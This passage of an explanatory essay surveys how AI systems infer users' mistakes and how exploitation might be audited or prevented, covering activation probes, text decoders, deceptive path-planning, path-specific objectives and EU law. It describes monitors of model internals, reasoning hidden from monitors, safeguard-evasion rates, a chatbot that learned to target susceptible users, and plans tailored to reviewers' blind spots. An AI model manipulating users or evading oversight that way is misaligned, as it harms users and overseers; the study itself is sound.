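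Holmov and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and used its answers as the standard for scoring. A score of 0.70 therefore means fairly good agreement with the model's answers, which may be wrong about the person. This standard is sensible because an auditor wants to know the model's picture of the user even if it is false, but it would fail if a model gave misleading answers.

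A model's representation of the user also affects its behavior. Holmov and colleagues altered the activations of Llama-3.1-8B so that it represented the sender of a harmful request as well-meaning instead of hostile. The model then refused 62% of the requests, down from 98%, although their wording hadn't changed. Altering how the model represented the user's gender had about as little effect as a random change.

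An auditor could use the same technique to look for exploitation, by making the model represent a user as more trusting and checking whether its advice gets worse. The test would compare two conversations that are identical word for word. The technique is still imprecise. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits changed the intended attribute 78% of the time, but also changed each of the others 37% of the time on average, so a change in the advice might have come from one of those instead.

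None of the 13 attributes is an expected mistake. A model can represent a user as trusting without detecting that they already have travel insurance. A probe for that specific oversight would be more useful. If the probe gave the same reading in both versions of a paired test, but the assistant warned the user less often in the version where its operator profited, an auditor could largely rule out that the assistant had failed to detect the oversight. I know of no simpler way to do this.

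### Translating activity into text

Probes detect only what researchers have trained them to detect. Other tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues trained a decoder to answer questions about how a model represents its user, and found that it worked better than asking the model. Their example is an assistant that infers that someone is paranoid and then reinforces their unfounded fears. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) presents a related tool that can recover users' attributes and information that models fail to report about themselves.

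Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool consists of two more copies of the language model. One turns activations into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to preserve information about what the model was representing.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English, and the tool helped researchers trace the cause. Its descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led them to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

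The descriptions also contain many false statements, even about the text the model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. A single statement that an assistant had noticed a user's confusion would therefore be poor evidence in a dispute, but the same claim at ten successive points would justify a closer look.

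*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's growing concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes written reasoning less useful to monitors. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to support some of its monitoring of deployed models, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

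Monitors of a model's internals are most useful when the model does something its operator didn't ask for. An operator who wants to exploit people may instruct the model to do so, and an investigator who can read those instructions has much less need to examine the internals.

### Why a tutor and a fraudster look alike

AI companies also have to watch for customers who misuse their models, and some do this by using probes to check the models' activations. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes examine both the request and the reply for signs of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons work, while Google DeepMind's examine only the request and look for cyberattacks. Known methods of evading safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every approach Google DeepMind tested.

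These systems look for dangerous content, but a request that helps someone exploit a mistake may contain none. A tutor who teaches older people about fraud might ask for the errors people make when they read an investment offer, a convincing example of a misleading offer, and a version for someone worried about their pension. A fraudster might ask for the same things. No system could tell the two apart from the request alone, because they differ in what they do with the answer.

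A company therefore has to examine the whole account. The tutor will probably ask for an explanation of each trick and perhaps a quiz. The fraudster may paste in replies from dozens of strangers and ask how to answer them, or open new accounts with the same payment card whenever the company closes one.

Suppose that one in 100 accounts that request these examples belongs to a fraudster. If tutors and fraudsters write the same requests, reading them leaves the probability that an account belongs to a fraudster at 1%. Now suppose that 60% of the fraudsters later paste in replies from many strangers, and that 0.5% of the tutors do so too, perhaps because they are helping students who have received suspicious messages. An account that does this has about a 55% chance of belonging to a fraudster. That is a good reason for an employee to investigate, but closing every such account automatically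 would punish almost as many tutors as fraudsters.

The company's own model may be easier to deceive. Holmov and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer requests when it represented the sender as well-meaning, so a fraudster has a reason to pose as a tutor. But they changed the model's activations directly, which an ordinary customer can't do, so their result doesn't show how well a false story would work.

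Account monitoring has large gaps. A fraudster can divide the work among several providers, so that none of them sees the whole pattern. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no provider watching. An operator can also use a commercial model only to infer what a customer has overlooked, and leave the exploitation to a human salesperson. The model's provider would then see the same question that a conscientious adviser might ask.

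### Who can see what

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers and journalists | The system's replies to test accounts, and whatever data the company releases | Instructions, activations, other users' conversations and the operator's earnings |
| AI providers | Requests, replies, instructions, account histories and their own models' activations | What customers do with the answers, and anything that happens on another company's systems |
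| Courts and regulators with access to records | Internal predictions, rules, messages, sales and losses | Whatever the company did not record or did not keep |

Outsiders can run a paired test with invented users, but they usually can't change the operator's interests. They can instead compare cases where those interests already differ. For example, they could check whether a shop's assistant mentions a price reduction as readily when the shop pays the refund as when the manufacturer does.

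They can also learn something about a system's hidden model of a user from its choices. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this through ordinary requests to somebody's AI agent. If the agent suggests vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, the method treats it as a hypothesis that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the request, then tries a different one, such as a catering order, to check whether the agent again chooses vegetarian food. The method recovered some of the information that agents held about their users, without access to stored records.

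This detection method is also dual-use. An auditor could use it to find out what an agent has inferred about a test user, but Li and colleagues developed it as an attack, and a fraudster could use it to learn about a real target from the target's own agent.

Providers can run the best paired tests, because they can change the instructions, repeat a scenario thousands of times and examine the activations. But a provider that is also the operator has a conflict of interest, since a company that makes money from its assistant's recommendations may not want to publish a 20-point gap. Some companies share data with outsiders. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, for example, offers a dataset to independent researchers who study how people use Claude. Outsiders who rely on such data can study only what the company has chosen to release.

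Courts and regulators can require a company to disclose information it would never publish. RTM's case, for example, revealed how high the gambling company had set its financial triggers, which outside testing would not have shown. But a lawsuit can take years, and it concerns one person's treatment, which may not be typical.

A regulator could run something like a paired test on real customers if it had a record of each prediction and of whether a warning followed. It would group customers for whom the company's program had predicted the same probability of a mistake and a similar loss, then check whether warnings became rarer as the company's gain increased. The customers in each group would never match as closely as two versions of one scenario, because those who bring in more money differ in other ways too. If the company deletes its predictions, the regulator can't tell whether the company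 failed to predict a customer's mistake or predicted it and gave no warning.

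## How exploitative use can be prevented

Tests for exploitation help only once there is a system to test. To prevent exploitation, a target can hide their goal, a developer can change what the system is rewarded for or build it without models of people, and lawmakers and companies can forbid certain uses. Any of these measures can also make it harder to help people.

### Hiding a goal

An exploiter who can't tell what someone wants will struggle to tell what that person has overlooked. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes how to travel while revealing as little as possible about the destination. In its example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of five destinations, and an enemy is waiting to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy can head for a false destination or take a route that fits several destinations equally well.

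The observer in their model expects people to take short routes. For each destination, it takes the distance still to go, subtracts the distance from the start, and favours the destination with the lowest result. At some point the real destination becomes the favourite and stays there. Masters and Sardina call the last position before this happens the last deceptive point. No route can bring that point closer to the real destination than

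(c + a − b) / 2

where a is the distance from the start to the real destination, b is the distance from the start to a decoy, and c is the distance between the two. If there are several decoys, the smallest result applies. The researchers who studied suspicious hospital robots used the same formula from the guard's side, to decide how near a scanner counted as loitering.

Masters and Sardina tested several strategies for hiding a destination on 50 routes through video game maps, with three decoys on each. The shortest routes had an average length of 215.9. Going to a decoy first hid the destination for as long as possible but raised the average length to 375.2. A search that rejected every position that would reveal the destination hid it for just as long with an average length of 248.7, only 15% more than the shortest routes.

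### What hiding does to a helper

Suppose someone is walking to a clinic four blocks east and six blocks north of their home. A library is four blocks west and six north. The person has forgotten their appointment letter, and the clinic turns away patients without one. An assistant on their phone could remind them. A courier would rather meet them at the clinic door and charge £30 to fetch the letter. The courier can reach the clinic in the time it takes to walk two blocks. The assistant and the courier both know about the letter and can see where the person is, but each waits to act until at least 80% sure of the destination.

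The person can hide their destination by walking north first. According to the formula, this works until they are (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4 blocks from the clinic. The observer gives the clinic and the library equal probability until the person turns east. The clinic's probability then rises to about 88%, assuming the observer's odds change by a factor of e for each block of difference.

| Route | Observers are sure after | Extra walking if the assistant warns then | Courier arrives in time? |
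|---|---|---|---|
| East, then north | 1 block | 2 blocks | Yes |
| North, then east | 7 blocks | 14 blocks | Yes |

Hiding the goal adds no distance, since both routes are ten blocks long, but acting on the assistant's warning then takes seven times as much effort. The courier still arrives in time. Hiding a goal works against exploiters who have to act early, such as the assassin, but does little against those who can wait for the mistake, such as the key seller.

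Concealment also has a limit as a defence, because people who can hide where they are going still can't choose to hide a mistake they haven't noticed.

### Clear to a friend, obscure to an enemy

The person could tell the assistant where they are going. Robots can similarly reveal their goals through their actions. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) shows that variants of one algorithm can produce both obscure and clear plans. An obscure plan leaves the observer with at least k possible goals, and a clear plan leaves at most j. For example, a robot that builds both chairs and tables can show that it is building a chair by picking up the seat first. If it starts with the legs, it could be building either.

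Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) asked whether a single plan could inform a friendly observer and keep a hostile one uncertain. In an example from *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. Only the friendly observer can tell which factory each package came from. If the truck collects one package from each factory, the friendly observer is left with four possible pairs. If it collects both from factory A, the friendly observer knows exactly which pair it has, while the hostile one still has to consider all six possible pairs.

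In larger tests with five possible goals, the planner separated the two observers much less well, leaving the enemy with an average of only about one to one and a half more possible goals than the friend. The method also depends on knowing what each observer can detect and, according to a footnote, can't work if both have the same sensors. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that accounts for several observers who each see only part of an area. It can keep a robot out of an untrusted observer's view, or deliberately keep it in view and make it seem to be heading somewhere else.

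The walker can create the necessary difference in knowledge by typing "clinic" into the assistant, provided the assistant's company doesn't share this with the courier. No such difference is possible when the helper and the exploiter are the same company. For example, a driver has to tell a navigation app their destination, and the app can then use it to decide whether to mention a wrong turn.

### Observers who learn from experience

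Masters and Sardina assumed an observer who doesn't expect deception. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still models the observer as passive and expecting the shortest path. This assumption is reasonable for a single journey, but less reasonable for a shop or a bank that sees the same customers repeatedly.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 encounters between a traveller and an observer who learned from each one. The observer saw between 40% and 60% of the route, guessed which of five destinations the traveller was heading for, and was then told the correct one. A fixed strategy for choosing ambiguous routes worked well at first, but the observer soon learned to recognise it. Changing the strategy after every encounter helped less than one might expect, because the traveller was always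 responding to what the observer had known in the previous encounter.

Cao and colleagues' own method also adjusts the traveller's starting strategy every two encounters, taking into account how the observer learns. It hid the destination best throughout, though its routes were slightly longer. But when simulated pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the traveller, they caught it more often in later encounters, whichever method it used. The traveller also received the observer's predictions after every encounter. Customers rarely find out what a shop predicted about them, so they would find it harder to adapt.

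### Predicting what an observer will wrongly believe

A person hiding from another person has an advantage because human observers make mistakes too. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) modelled those mistakes in *Extended Goal Recognition*. Unlike ordinary goal inference, which estimates what someone wants, their method estimates what a fallible observer will think that person wants.

The modelled observer has three weaknesses:

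- **Confirmation bias.** The observer's previous beliefs become the prior for the next step, and they grow more confident whenever a step fits what they expected.
- **Selective attention.** When several things happen at once, the observer notices only one of them. It is the one that scores highest when the model multiplies how striking an event is by how well it fits a plausible plan.
- **Memory decay.** Old observations fade until the observer forgets them, and this can include where the person started.

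The new probability of a goal is proportional to its previous probability multiplied by exp(−β × d), where d is how far the person would have gone out of their way if that were their goal, and β is the observer's confidence, from 0 to 1. When confidence is high, one step can make a goal look almost certain, and this is hard to reverse with later evidence.

Masters, Kirley and Smith illustrate the effect with someone who zigzags between two decoys and ends up at a third place. On arrival, an ordinary model gives the true destination a 49% probability, higher than either decoy. The biased observer gives it 4% and remains 96% sure the person is going to the first decoy. Under the earlier formula, nobody could hide a destination they had already reached. This worked example follows from its assumptions and doesn't measure how often real observers are fooled.

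Stage magic provides better evidence that such errors are reliable, as Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) point out in *Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic*. A magician can perform the same routine every night and mislead each new audience in the same way, without any personal information about the spectators, who all expect a trick.

This defence therefore also models errors, specifically the observer's. A customer could use it to mislead a pushy salesperson, and a fraudster could use it to look like a bank employee. Masters, Kirley and Smith add that it could help a cooperative robot avoid being misunderstood.

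### How the eyes give a plan away

A person who disguises their movements may still look at what they want. Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, tested whether a program could use people's gaze to recognize their goals. In one study, 30 people steered a vehicle to a destination on a simple map. In the other, 40 people played Ticket to Ride, a board game about building railways, on a computer. In some rounds they tried to mislead an observer with their eyes.

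The new program treats long looks at places far from the player's moves as a sign of deception and adjusts its probabilities accordingly. The table shows the average probability each program gave to the player's real goal.

| Game and behaviour | Moves only | Moves and gaze, assuming honest gaze | Moves and gaze, allowing for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, honest | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| Driving, deceptive moves | 35% | 38% | 39% |
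| Driving, deceptive moves and gaze | 40% | 30% | 41% |
| Ticket to Ride, natural gaze | 20% | 49% | 54% |
| Ticket to Ride, deceptive gaze | 12% | 45% | 59% |

In the driving game, gaze led to earlier predictions but hardly improved their accuracy, and a program that treated deceptive gaze as honest did worse than one that ignored it. Gaze made a much bigger difference in Ticket to Ride. Le and colleagues think this is because a driver can remember one square without looking at it, but someone planning several railway routes has to keep checking the map.

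If so, goals are hardest to hide in complicated tasks, where people are also most likely to overlook something. This is not yet a common problem because few websites can track a visitor's eyes. It may become one with headsets, which measured pupil size in the experiment where a chatbot read its listeners' reactions.

### Changing what earns a reward

Hiding leaves the target to prevent exploitation, but a developer can instead try to build a system that has no incentive to influence people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from the idea of "delicate state", meaning any part of the world that is easy to manipulate and for which the right reward is hard to specify. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a developer to specify which beliefs a program should encourage.

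Consider a program that recommends articles and earns a reward for each click. Its recommendations lead to clicks by two routes:

- recommendation → click
- recommendation → user's preferences → later clicks

The program can earn its reward by showing people things they already like, or by changing what they like, perhaps to something more predictable. Because the second method works by changing the user's preferences, the program has an incentive to control them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers an informal test for such an incentive: if the program could set the user's preferences separately from its other effects, would that choice affect its reward?

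A path-specific objective rewards a program for the effects of its actions, except those that come through changes to a delicate state, such as people's preferences. To score an action, the developer calculates the reward it would earn if that state had developed as it would under a default action. The program can still change people's preferences, but it earns no reward for doing so.

The key seller example, with hypothetical figures, shows what this safeguard can and can't do. A program sells keys in the maze at a price of 8 to people who have certainly overlooked the second door. If the program stays silent, which is the default action, half of those who get stuck buy a key. If it adds a countdown clock, 90% do. If it warns them about the door, they fetch a free key and buy nothing.

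| Action | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the person | 0 | 4 |
| Stay silent | 4 | 4 |
| Stay silent, then start a countdown clock | 7.2 | 4 |

Ordinary training would teach the program to use the clock. The path-specific reward removes this incentive to manipulate, because using the clock earns the program no more than staying silent. But the program also has no reason to warn anybody, and if it stays silent, it still benefits from the mistake. The developer would need to add a rule that makes the program prefer warning to silence.

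If the default action were a warning, all three rewards would be zero, because someone who has been warned doesn't buy a key. The method can therefore remove the profit from silence only if the developer has already decided that the person was owed a warning. The same choice of comparison determined whether the seller's silence counted as harm.

In a similar example from the paper, a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but somebody is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A program with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, since it gets no credit for moving the person. But if the person falls in by accident, this program takes the short path.

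### Evidence and limits

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on simulated recommendation systems with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

Users' preferences still changed, even when the recommendations were completely random, because seeing an article made users like that type more. Removing an incentive to cause harm is enough only if the system is unlikely to cause it by accident, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear arguments from many directions, but they regard proving stability as an open problem.

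The developer also needs a correct causal diagram and a way to observe what people believe. Beyond a single step, experiments can't in general isolate the effect of one route through the diagram, so the developer must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Nobody has such a diagram for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about everything.

Giving a program no credit for changing people's beliefs could severely limit how much it helps them. Tutors help by changing students' beliefs, so a tutoring program would have no incentive to teach. A developer could protect only people's preferences, not their factual beliefs. That would allow tutoring, but it would also let a manipulator keep someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes. Only a developer who wants to avoid exploitation will use the method, since a fraudster has no reason to.

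### Keeping models of people out

A more drastic approach is to build systems that don't model people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for caution about human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay about very capable future AI. One of their main arguments is that a system that has learned what people approve of may produce plans that look good to reviewers, which makes the reviewers' approval weaker evidence that the plans are good. A system with no model of its reviewers can't tailor its plans to their blind spots. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted researchers to put more effort into designs without human models, alongside the existing work, but did not call for a ban on human models.

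They also recognised the difficulty that many useful tasks involve people. In the maze, for example, the helper needed the error model as much as the seller did.

A system can also acquire a model of people without being designed to. Ordinary language models learn enough from human-written text to predict many human choices and infer things about their users. It is too late to keep human models out of these systems, but it may still be possible to keep them out of narrow ones, such as a system that designs proteins or checks proofs.

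A more practical version would withhold information about individuals. An assistant that deletes old conversations would have less information about each user's habitual mistakes, though it would also be less able to help with them. Deleting conversations would not prevent the exploitation of mistakes that most people make, which were all the chess engines needed.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

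The remaining option is to let systems model people but forbid some uses. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains three relevant bans, which have applied since February 2025.

One ban in the EU's AI Act covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause them significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Another ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm. Both apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't defend itself by saying that nobody intended the distortion. That matters for systems like the simulated therapy chatbot that learned by itself to target susceptible users.

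The Act's threshold of significant harm excludes many cases. The price of a key does not meet it, however carefully the seller timed the offer. The Act's recitals state that harm may accumulate over time, which would help to show significant harm when a company takes small sums from the same person every week. It is less clear that this helps when a company takes a small sum once from each of a million people.

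The list of vulnerabilities also fits error-aware inference poorly. It covers age, disability and economic situation, but anyone can sometimes fail to think ahead to a second door. Exploiting that lapse would have to fall under the ban on manipulative techniques, and staying silent may not count as a technique.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these terms. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and assessments should consider its severity, scale and duration, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

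The third ban covers using AI to predict whether a person will commit an offence when the prediction is based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits. It doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, or customs tools that use known trafficking routes to predict where smuggled goods are likely to be.

The Act doesn't apply to the Border Patrol's programme, which is American. A European copy might be illegal if it flagged individual drivers as likely smugglers solely by analysing their movements, which EU data protection law counts as profiling. Flagging a road would not be illegal. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

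These bans place few limits on systems that help people. The recitals allow lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, and an assistant does not harm users by warning them.

The effect of the EU AI Act's Article 5 prohibitions on exploiters depends on enforcement. Since August 2025, regulators have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But many member states missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities responsible, and no regulator had announced a fine under Article 5 by the end of 2025. Violations are also hard to prove, because the regulator has to show that the system distorted a decision and that harm was likely to follow. Paired tests and companies' records of their own predictions would help regulators prove a case.

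### Consumer law and personalised prices

The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act is aimed at everyday selling, where the harm is often too small for Article 5 to apply. Between July and October 2025, the Commission consulted the public on problems including manipulative interface design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits consumers' weaknesses. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the act will not create new duties for companies for some time.

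The United States has no federal law specifically about personalised prices, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in general. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it doesn't restrict the price itself. Lawmakers in several other states have proposed banning the practice.

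Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't hinder people who use these models to help, but it addresses only one kind of exploitation. A company has to show a notice if it charges naive customers more, but not if it charges everyone the same and uses its data to decide whom to leave uninformed.

### Company thresholds

Some AI developers set their own limits. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which lists capabilities that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's experiments on how often models try to manipulate people, and how well they succeed, provide the kind of evidence it needs to judge how close a model is to that threshold.

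OpenAI took the opposite approach in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its *Preparedness Framework*. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead, for example by restricting political campaigning. Either approach binds only the company that adopts it, and that company can later abandon it. A threshold for severe harm is a sensible way to decide when a model needs special safeguards, but it hardly applies to a shop that uses the model to sell unnecessary insurance.

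### What each rule covers

| Use | Article 5 | Digital Fairness Act, as planned | New York's pricing law | Google DeepMind's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Rarely, as losing a game is seldom significant harm | Possibly, for purchases inside video games | Only if a purchase has a personalised price | No |
| Persuasion | If it is manipulative and likely to cause significant harm | If it is commercial | No | Yes, if the harm is severe and widespread |
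| Fraud | Yes, for serious losses, though fraud is already a crime | Little effect | No | Only on a very large scale |
| Selling | Only with significant harm | Yes, this is its main subject | Yes, but only by requiring a notice | Unlikely |
| Surveillance | Predicting individuals' crimes from profiling alone | No | No | No |

None of these rules clearly covers the silent key seller. The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, from 2005, comes closer because it forbids traders to leave out important information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. But courts usually take this consumer to be reasonably observant and careful, and such a person would have noticed the second door. The directive makes some allowance for especially vulnerable groups, but an error model can identify one ordinary person who has missed something most people would have seen. To cover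 that case, the law would have to take into account what the seller knew this particular customer had overlooked.
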